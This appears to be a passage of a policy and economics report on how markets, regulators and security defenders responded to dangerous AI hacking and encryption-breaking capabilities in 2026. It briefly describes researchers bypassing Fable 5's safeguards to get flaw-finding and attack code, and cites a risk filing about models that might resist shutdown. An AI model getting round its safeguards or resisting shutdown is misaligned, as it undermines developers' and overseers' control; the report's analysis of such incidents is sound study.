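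The developer also faces legal and political risk. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a new capability would add $150 billion if the company could sell it, which investors think is 60% likely. They also see a 10% chance of government restrictions that would cost the company $300 billion. The company's value should then rise by $90 billion minus $30 billion, or $60 billion. If the chance of restrictions were 30%, the gain would disappear. A more frightening capability can therefore be worth less to shareholders even if it is worth more to customers, because it may make restrictions more likely.

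This risk became real in June 2026, when the export-control order made Anthropic disable its two newest models while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026), adding that anyone investing in these companies should have expected the government to step in. Nobody can directly measure how investors reacted to the order, because Anthropic's shares did not trade on an exchange until November.

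### Measuring a reaction

Economists measure such reactions with an event study, which compares an asset's actual return with the return they would have expected without the news:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the asset's return on the day and M is the market's. β is how strongly the asset usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate α and β from earlier months.

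Shares in Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security, rose 14.2% on Thursday 3 December, the first full trading day after the NSA's warning, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Snaps Winning Streak as Salesforce, Nvidia Tumble*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.06%. Assuming α is 0 and β is 1.2, the expected return was 0.07% and the abnormal return was about 14.1%. The choice of β hardly matters because the market barely moved. If the shares' abnormal returns normally vary by about 2.5 percentage points from day to day, this one was more than five times the usual size, so chance is a poor explanation.

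The calculation shows only that something unusual happened to Palo Alto Networks that day, not that the warning caused it. Causation is harder to establish for assets whose prices were already moving a lot.

### Bitcoin and security shares in December

Bitcoin, which trades around the clock, stood above $59,000 on Wednesday afternoon and fell as low as $50,018 on Thursday, according to NDTV Profit's *Historic Wipeout*. By about 7:45 on Friday morning in New York it had recovered to $52,245, but that afternoon it fell to $48,260, roughly 18% below its Wednesday price. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost about 2% over the same two days. If bitcoin usually moves twice as far as the Nasdaq, its expected return was −4% and its abnormal return was about −14%.

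If investors had previously ignored the risk of encryption being broken, and a break would make bitcoin worthless, a 14% fall would mean they now saw a 14% chance of a break. This is probably too high, because some of the selling was automatic. A trader who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of bitcoin loses everything if the price falls 10%, so the exchange sells the position before then. That sale pushes the price down further and triggers more sales. Exchanges closed more than $2.7 billion of cryptocurrency positions in this way on Thursday. The Block's *Bitcoin falls under $49,000 for the first time since February 2024* (2026) reports over $1 billion for the 24 hours to Friday afternoon, some of which may also be counted in the $2.7 billion.

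Bitcoin had also been falling before the warning. It lost 23% in November, its worst month since June 2022, while investors withdrew a record amount from American bitcoin funds, according to an Associated Press report carried as myMotherLode's *Bitcoin tumbles below $50,000 as AI advances spread anxiety*. NDTV Profit also mentions higher US interest rates and the flow of money into AI shares. James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares thought that fears about encryption had contributed significantly to the fall, but that investors' fragile confidence had made them unusually receptive to those fears, according to IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin Price Crashes 12% To Two-Year Low*. Thursday's fall is better evidence of the warning's effect than Friday's, because on Friday morning the US government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of about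 90,000.

Rumours of a breakthrough may have contributed to November's fall, however. Cryptocurrency investors were following them by the end of that month, so some may have sold before the NSA said anything. A measurement that starts on 2 December would miss any such early selling.

Another way to isolate the effect is to compare bitcoin with similar assets. Alex Saunders of Citigroup argued that the quantum threat posed a challenge to bitcoin that it did not pose to ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, because people hold bitcoin as a store of value and its users are slower to agree on upgrades. On Friday afternoon, ether was down about 2% on the day, while bitcoin was down more than 7%. This fits his argument, but he did not explain why two other large cryptocurrencies, solana and XRP, fell by 6% to 10%.

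dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026) reported that shares in the security companies Fortinet, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose by up to 14% on Thursday, and shares in Cisco and IBM by up to 8.7%. Some traders attributed part of the gains to short-covering, in which investors who have bet on a fall buy shares back to limit their losses.

Makers of quantum computers gained the most in the dpa-AFX report, with Quantinuum up almost 28% and IonQ up 20%. This is odd, because a faster move to post-quantum encryption should make quantum computers less valuable for codebreaking, and nothing in the warning suggested that the machines had improved. Investors may have bought the shares just because they associated the companies with the word "quantum".

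All these prices reflect the NSA's warning and the technology companies' appeal that followed. OpenAI and Anthropic did not confirm the weaknesses until Saturday, when the stock market was closed.

### The same shares after Mythos

Eight months earlier, news of another dangerous capability had pushed many of the same shares down. They fell on 27 March, the day after the leak about Claude Mythos (ShareCompare, 2026), and again on 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*).

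| Company | 27 March, during trading | 9 April, close | 3 December, close |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | −5.4% | −7.5% | up to +14% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −5.5% | −3.9% | +14.2% |
| Zscaler | −5.6% | −11.4% | +14.3% |
| Cloudflare | not reported | −8.6% | +13.2% |

The difference most likely arose from what each capability meant for these companies' sales. Mythos could find software flaws, which is close to what some security firms sell, so investors worried that AI would replace those firms. The December capability threatened encryption that thousands of organisations would have to replace, probably with outside help. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had early access to Mythos as partners in Project Glasswing, but this did not protect their share prices in April.

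The April falls are weaker evidence than they look, because software shares were falling generally. A large fund of American software companies lost 3.9% that day and closed at its lowest level since November 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). With the fund's return as the expected return, Palo Alto Networks had an abnormal return of zero, CrowdStrike −3.6% and Zscaler −7.5%. Zscaler also had separate bad news that day, a downgrade by the brokerage BTIG over concerns about demand and competition, according to *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (Chauhan and Carew, 2026).

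But subtracting the fund's return may remove part of the effect. The strategist Michael O'Rourke told Chauhan and Carew that Mythos had exposed the weakness of existing software and shown how fast AI was catching up with the companies that make it. If investors agreed, the news hurt the whole sector, and comparing one software company with the others would miss the shared loss. Investors had other worries, such as the health of private lending to technology firms.

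The two-day delay is also a problem. According to a fuller version of the Reuters story in TechCentral, hopes for a ceasefire between the United States and Iran had lifted shares on Wednesday, and concern about AI returned on Thursday as the truce began to look fragile. That is plausible, but an analyst who sees the prices before choosing which day to examine can usually find a day that fits the explanation.

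### Studies of other AI announcements

Markets have taken days to react to a new AI model before. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares how markets responded to two Chinese models that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after analysts had studied the model. Shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 17%. Markets reacted almost immediately to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell 35.1% and 17.1%.

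The S&P 500 lost 1.5% in both cases, but Taboga argues that investors learned something different each time. DeepSeek said it had trained R1 very cheaply, which suggested that the industry might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was priced much more like its American competitors, so the main news was that another company could now supply such a model. He warns that his figures do not measure causal effects, since other important news in both periods could have enlarged or offset the reaction.

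A study of many releases can average out some of this noise. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured how closely each company's shares moved with growth in the use of AI models. Over the five days around a release by a leading developer, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7%. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the difference to 0.9% and weakened the evidence for it.

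*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined a handful of announcements about AI agents in early 2026. Around 24 February, the sharpest share-price falls were among the companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. The study had only eight such companies and describes its result as exploratory. Trading was about twice its normal level both in their shares and in those of a comparison group.

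These studies support the general idea that investors distinguish between winners and losers from a new AI capability. None separates the effect of a capability's danger from that of its usefulness, and the same model is usually both dangerous and useful.

### Lithium and the hydrogen bomb

Share prices can also reveal a secret. In the early 1950s Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material the United States was using as fuel in its new hydrogen bomb, but RAND's physicists would not tell him. He used government publications to identify companies that produced the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and then compared the companies' share prices. Shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others. Alchian named lithium in a memo, which RAND withdrew and destroyed within days.

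Newhard (2014) repeated Alchian's analysis in *The Stock Market Speaks*, using prices from around the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, when the United States first tested a bomb with solid lithium fuel. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within three weeks of the test, ended the month up 28%, and gained 461% over the year. Newhard calls Alchian's memo the first event study.

Nobody knows exactly how the information reached the market. Someone who knew about the government's orders may have bought shares, or investors may have seen the company's sales growing without knowing why. Alchian later recalled that the price rose in the months before the test, but Newhard's clearest result is for the weeks after it, when newspapers were already speculating about the bomb. Lithium also had ordinary uses, such as in grease. Alchian's method worked because he had a short list of materials, each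 with a few identifiable suppliers. In the search model, the share price was a hint that ruled out nearly every other approach.

Dube, Kaplan and Naidu found a similar pattern in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (2011). They studied American companies that stood to regain property seized by foreign governments if the CIA overthrew those governments. When US officials made a top-secret decision to authorise a coup, the shares of a fully nationalised company rose by an average of 9% more than expected over four days.

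A broken encryption method would be harder to identify this way. RSA and elliptic curves have no small supplier like Lithium Corporation, and organisations that replace either one buy much the same products. Bitcoin is the closest equivalent, since it depends on elliptic curves. But its price fell in December mostly because of what investors had read in the NSA's warning, so the fall does not confirm that elliptic curves have the weakness.

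### Danger and a developer's valuation

A developer that profits from alarming news has a reason to produce more of it. Peterson (2026) reports in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, around the time of the Mythos announcement.

Anthropic's sales grew faster than its valuation. Revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February and more than $47 billion in May, so the valuation fell from about 27 times annual sales to at most 20.5 times. At the February ratio, the company would have been worth nearly $1,300 billion in May. Mythos may have attracted some of the new customers, but about half of the growth came too early for Mythos to have caused it. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) put revenue at $30 billion a year by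 10 April, three days after the announcement. Investors often pay a lower multiple of sales as a company grows, so the May valuation could still include a premium for Mythos, but the figures can be explained without one.

The December warning allows a more direct test, because Anthropic had been listed since 19 November. Its shares closed 8.3% higher on 3 December, at $121.04, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic-Aktie im Höhenflug* (2026). The day's gain added well over $100 billion to the company's value. Investors had a commercial reason to like the news, since Anthropic has called cybersecurity "one of our most important near-term opportunities", quoted in MarketWatch's *Anthropic shares reach a new high as cybersecurity fears spike* (2026).

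But the shares had been rising quickly for days. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives their low point as $73.85, on 25 November. By the close on 2 December they had risen about 51%, an average of more than 8% per trading day, so the gain on 3 December was not unusual for that week. An event study would normally determine whether the gain was unusual by estimating α and β from months of earlier prices, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only nine days.

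### Warnings as marketing

Outsiders who think a company benefits from frightening people will discount its warnings. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and they expect the company to warn 90% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is not. A warning then raises their estimate to about 69%. If they think marketing would lead the company to warn about half of its harmless models, the same warning raises their estimate only to 31%. An honest company loses credibility if outsiders think other companies, or its own sales staff, exaggerate.

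The charge has some support in the case of Mythos. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was a responsible initiative but also very good for Anthropic's brand, particularly among the heads of corporate security who might buy its products. Anthropic may also have given up few sales by withholding the model. Richard Whaling of the security start-up Charlemagne Labs thought the company probably lacked the computing power to offer such a large model widely. There is also a precedent for a false alarm. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to write fake news, then released it in full nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

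Independent tests are the best evidence against the charge that a developer's warnings are just advertising. Besides the British results, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which models try to develop working attacks on software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1. A developer can still use a real capability as advertising, but its claims about that capability would be true.

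The danger associated with Anthropic has also lost it money and freedom. A company that wanted only publicity would not have hoped for the June order. Anthropic also did not make danger central to its pitch to investors. The registration statement for its share sale, known as an S-1, mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks the company was trying to sound as normal as possible and played the danger down considerably. If fear reliably raised the share price, the S-1 would have been an obvious place to emphasize the danger.

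The NSA issued the encryption warning and asked the companies to pause the research, so the warning is hard to explain as a developer's marketing. Some of the people who repeated it had something to gain. Cloudflare's shares rose 13.2% the day after its CEO, Matthew Prince, told people not to ignore the warning.

### What a listed company has to disclose

Once a developer sells shares to the public, it has to explain its risks to shareholders. Under American law, a fact is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its size. A 2% chance of a government order that would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company is an expected loss of $15 billion, which many investors would want to know about.

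Anthropic's S-1 is 335 pages long, and 93 of those pages describe risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", models that might resist being shut down, and criminals who might use its products for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. The company also said that foreign states or its own employees might steal its secrets. These warnings do not necessarily contradict thezvi's reading, because companies list every risk they can think of partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors are used to skimming such lists.

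In its S-1 filing, Anthropic said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify capabilities it ought to restrict, or that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company also warned that fast-changing laws made it uncertain how it could develop, deploy and sell its models.

General warnings like these may not be enough if the company knows something specific. American companies do not have to publish every material fact immediately, but they must not make their statements misleading by leaving facts out. Courts have allowed shareholders to sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. A developer that says it "may" discover a capability the government wants to restrict, when it has already discovered one, could face the same complaint.

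The government's wish for secrecy only partly solves this problem. Securities rules bar classified information from public filings, but the NSA can't easily classify the companies' encryption findings. A company that stays quiet because of an informal request may have to justify its silence to shareholders without being able to cite those rules.

Anthropic filed its S-1 in late October and sold its shares on 19 November, about two weeks before it confirmed the encryption weaknesses. By then it had probably discussed them with officials, if VandeHei's account is right. Someone who sold at $74 on 25 November might argue that the findings would have changed their decision, but they would struggle to show that the findings caused the later rise. The claim would also depend on what Anthropic knew when it sold the shares, and the company is still withholding the dates of its discoveries.

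## How regulators and defenders respond

Investors could react to the warnings within minutes by selling, but regulators first had to find a legal power that fitted the problem, and many of the organisations they wanted to protect needed years to replace old equipment. Regulators and these organisations still moved faster in 2026, once they knew what the models could do, than they had in response to years of predictions. But they relied on the developers for much of what they knew, and some of the government's actions gave developers a reason to disclose less in future.

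### Why regulators wait for proof

Donald Trump campaigned on repealing President Biden's 2023 order on AI and then repealed it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). But eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he signed his own order on AI and hacking. Researchers had warned about models like Mythos Preview long before its April announcement, so the main change was that the evidence had become stronger.

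A regulator can reasonably ignore a forecast. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous capability will appear within a year. Preparing now would cost 20. If it waits and the capability appears, a hurried response would cost 50, including the damage done in the meantime. Waiting costs 15 on average, so it is the better choice. Once the capability exists, the regulator can no longer hope to avoid the expense, because responding costs 50 and doing nothing might cost 100.

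This reasoning assumes that the regulator hears about the capability as soon as it exists. If the developer hides it, the regulator learns of it from an attack, and the loss is the full 100. If the probability of hiding is h, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (50 + 50h), which exceeds 20 when h is above one-third. A regulator that disregards forecasts is therefore relying on developers to disclose the capability.

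### Bank supervisors in Britain and the euro area

A week after the Mythos announcement, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told an audience in New York that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". According to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he said central banks and financial regulators had to understand the model quickly. The European Central Bank began quietly asking banks about their defences, according to the New York Times report in the Miami Herald.

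Central banks supervise banks, not AI developers, so they could make a bank answer questions about its own systems but needed Anthropic's cooperation to learn what threats those systems might face. Britain could use the AI Security Institute's tests. The European Commission had met Anthropic at least three times by late April but still had no access, because the two sides had not agreed on how to share the model. The head of Germany's cybersecurity agency had to rely on a meeting with Anthropic staff in San Francisco. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic later agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, on the weaknesses Mythos had found in the financial system's defences.

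The first official assessments were hard to reconcile. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the financial industry was "prepared" for the new risks (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). The group included the banks themselves, so this was partly a self-assessment. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. The April tests do not fully support that claim, because the simulated networks had no active defenders.

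Organisations with access to the model could use it to find flaws in their own software. R&D World (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

### From a voluntary order to a shutdown

By its own account, Anthropic began working closely with US officials on a new policy around 21 April. The result was the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability and made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other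 trusted partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

The trigger was therefore a model's capability rather than its size or training cost. R&D World notes that the cheap models with downloadable weights fell below the threshold for the time being. It also reports that the review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. Even 30 days is a long time in an industry where, by one count, the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023.

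Seven days after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating an attack. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the administration, where his call and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly caused a panic.

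The Commerce Department's export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the company understood the bypass to consist essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A senior White House official gave a different account, telling Politico that export controls were a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to work with them. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* relays the remark and adds that Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

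Anthropic later tested how much the bypass had exposed. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could reproduce the attack code. If those results are right, the directive could not have kept the demonstrated ability out of China.

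Officials may have been more worried about the next bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the strongest hacking system anyone had released. Anthropic replied that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. The two sides thus disagreed about how strongly a small failure in the safeguards predicts a large one, and neither has published evidence that settles the question.

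The legal basis was weak too. A Harvard Law Review essay explains that the government could treat access to the model as an export of its future outputs, but the Commerce Department had said that potential access to something that doesn't exist yet is not a release. The department could instead have listed the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule it had rescinded in May 2025.

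### The experts' letter

Two days after the directive, a group of security specialists published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. By 16 June nearly 150 people had signed.

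The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders would lose a useful tool while attackers kept theirs. Many of them regularly used other models for the same work, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported ordinary defensive work. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

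The first argument is convincing for the Amazon bypass but less convincing for Mythos itself. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, and Mythos Preview had clearly outscored its rivals in the US government's test. The signatories' own work also gives them a reason to want access. But their prediction about the fix was right. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

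The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not keep these commitments.

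### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that several steps have together given the United States a de facto licensing system for advanced AI models. By his account, the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. In a Lawfare article in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still did not know which models the administration's unpublished framework covered. It was also unclear whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose the access that produced the best public evidence about Mythos.

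People with different politics concluded that the June order introduced a form of licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as the start of an involuntary approval system. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

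In practice, the government can delay a model for long enough to matter commercially, whether or not it would win in court. Just Security argues that the order created no permit requirement and could not lawfully have done so, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose one without authority from Congress. But a company would have to sue to get that ruling, and it might lose weeks of sales while it waited. Anthropic thought the directive was wrong but complied, and lost nineteen days, about two-fifths of the typical gap between major releases.

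### OpenAI's lighter treatment

OpenAI also had models with advanced hacking skills. It limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners, much as Anthropic had limited Mythos. The ordinary GPT-5.5 stayed on sale in June, although it had performed nearly as well as Mythos Preview in the British tests and could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding.

On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with officials, and said the government had requested this. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from this that Anthropic was not being singled out. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

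OpenAI got a request and a twelve-day delay, while Anthropic got a legal order and had to withdraw products that people were already using. The difference is partly due to timing, since OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6 and had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The strength of the models also matters, because a bypass is more dangerous when the model is more capable.

But there is also a political explanation. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were fighting over the designation in court. Axios reported that the administration described a security researcher who was helping Anthropic as a "radical Democrat". Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart from one order against one company and one request to another, and without published criteria, suspicions of a political motive are hard to dispel. The Center for American Progress, which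 is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate.

### Replacing the encryption

Defenders had an easier decision in December because governments had been planning the move to post-quantum cryptography for years. In November 2024, NIST proposed phasing out RSA and elliptic curves by 2035. New equipment for American national security systems had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and all such systems had to be converted by 2035, according to Mondaq's *Migrating From Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the mandatory federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Officials also planned to require federal contractors to meet NIST's standards by the end of 2030 (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026).

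The NSA's advisory of 2 December mostly told organisations to do sooner what they had already been told to do. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, system owners should find out where they use vulnerable algorithms, require the approved ones in new purchases, and make sure their systems can change algorithms again later. The agency gave priority to firmware, the basic software built into a device. A device checks a digital signature before it accepts new firmware, and the owner may be unable to change that check after buying the device.

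The NSA's approved algorithms had not changed, and Stern (2026), who presented the list in March, expected no major revisions. The list includes the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as well as AES with 256-bit keys.

| Who | Deadline before the warning | Change by early December |
|---|---|---|
| New US national security purchases | 1 January 2027 | None announced |
| US federal systems | 2030 | None announced |
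| Britain, mainly large organisations | Start of 2031 | None announced |
| EU high-risk systems | End of 2030 | None announced |
| Cloudflare | 2029 | 2027, with most critical systems by the end of March |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |

The companies brought their deadlines forward by years, while the governments kept theirs despite having been briefed too. A company can decide to upgrade its own systems, but an official deadline applies to thousands of organisations with old hardware, many of which could not meet a much earlier date. The companies' dates are therefore probably a better guide to how urgent well-informed people think the problem is.

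Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSVN. Small businesses that use modern devices would get the upgrade through automatic updates. The 70% figure overstates progress because popular websites and browsers account for most traffic, while a power station's control system may send very little and be much harder to replace.

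### Data that is already stolen

A software company can fix a flaw and protect every customer who installs the update, but an encryption upgrade only changes how computers agree on keys in future, so it can't protect messages a spy has already recorded. If the recording covers the whole connection, including the step in which the two computers agreed on a key, the spy can wait for a way to break that step, recover the key and read everything.

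The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for this danger. Some of the data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret plus the years the upgrade will take exceed the years until someone can break the old encryption.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, upgrading its encryption will take three, and an adversary will be able to break the old encryption in five. Records sent during the past five years will still be sensitive when the break comes, as will everything sent before the upgrade is complete, so eight years of traffic are exposed. Finishing the upgrade in one year would reduce that to six, but the hospital can do nothing about the five years of traffic a spy may already have recorded. If AI brings the break forward to two years from now, nine years of traffic are exposed even with the one-year upgrade.

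Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that organisations now had less time to limit the damage from stolen data. They can make some of it worthless by changing passwords and retiring old keys, but they can't change a patient's diagnosis or the name of a former informant.

Digital signatures carry less of this risk, because an old signature is no use to a forger once devices have stopped accepting that kind of signature. Organisations therefore have good reason to upgrade key agreement before signatures, except where they are buying devices whose signature checks they won't be able to change.

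### When reporting brings restrictions

Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, let the government test Fable's safeguards before release, and then had to withdraw its two newest models. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the encryption weaknesses, and the NSA asked them to pause the research. The government may have been right both times, but other developers have seen that reporting such findings can set back their own work.

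Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, and that misuse would cost the company $200 million if it had not found the capability first. Releasing the model untested then has an expected cost of $40 million. Testing costs $5 million and lets the company prevent the misuse, but if the company finds the capability and reports it, there is a probability q of restrictions that would cost $300 million. The expected cost of testing and reporting any finding is therefore 5 + 60q million dollars. The company will do both if q is below about 58%. If q is 70%, the expected cost is $47 million, and the company is better off releasing the model untested.

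A duty to report test results can discourage companies from testing. A company that may keep bad results to itself loses nothing by testing. If it must report whatever it finds but has no duty to look, it can avoid reporting bad news by not testing. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in 2012 that firms may learn less about their products' dangers under mandatory disclosure for this reason. They also found that the effect disappears if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, because they then save nothing by staying ignorant.

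There is little sign so far that developers have stopped disclosing what they find. Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in full about a month after the directive ended, and the Center for American Progress mentions numerous disclosures of models hacking into real systems. In their December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic defended testing as a way to give defenders time. But this evidence is biased, since a company that had stopped looking for dangerous capabilities would have nothing to disclose, and outsiders would not notice.

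Developers could also respond by removing abilities that defenders rely on. Security leaders told Axios that developers might do this to avoid being punished for those abilities. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a product that its own customers were using, so the next company to find a weakness in a partner's safeguards may tell only the partner. A less friendly company might instead report a minor finding to officials in the hope of getting a rival's model withdrawn.

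### Bird flu, 2011 to 2013

Virologists had this conflict with regulators long before AI companies did. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams funded by the US government, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier described his result at a conference in September 2011, so the public could know that such a virus could be made months before the methods were published.

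That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never asked for this before. In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

The board reversed itself at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made it clearer that the new viruses were less deadly than many people had feared. Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching his virus through the air. Board members also heard that health officials could use the list of mutations to watch for dangerous strains in birds. Officials had not found a practical way to give the details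 only to scientists who needed them. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

The pause lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days. During that year the US government started reviewing risky experiments on certain viruses and bacteria before funding them, and soon afterwards it set special conditions for funding work like Fouchier's. Reviewing experiments in advance was an improvement on arguing over a finished paper, but it didn't end the dispute. In October 2014 the government stopped funding a wider group of such experiments for three years. Nobody has traced an outbreak or an attack to either paper, though this doesn't show that publishing them was safe.

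The case for withholding details is stronger for the encryption weaknesses. Health officials needed to know the mutations to look for them, whereas a bank can replace RSA without knowing how to break it. Secrecy about encryption can also be temporary, because once people have upgraded, the method is mainly useful for decrypting old recordings. A recipe for a contagious virus does not become harmless after a similar date.

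Regulators have less power over AI laboratories, however. The American government could set conditions on bird flu research because it funded that research. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for most of their own research, so a rule that depends on public funding would not apply to them.

### Proposed remedies

California's 2025 law on advanced AI already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A theft of model weights that injured someone would count, but a model's discovery of a weakness in encryption might not if it harmed nobody. A wider duty to report would need to come with a duty to test, because developers could otherwise avoid reporting dangerous capabilities by not looking for them.

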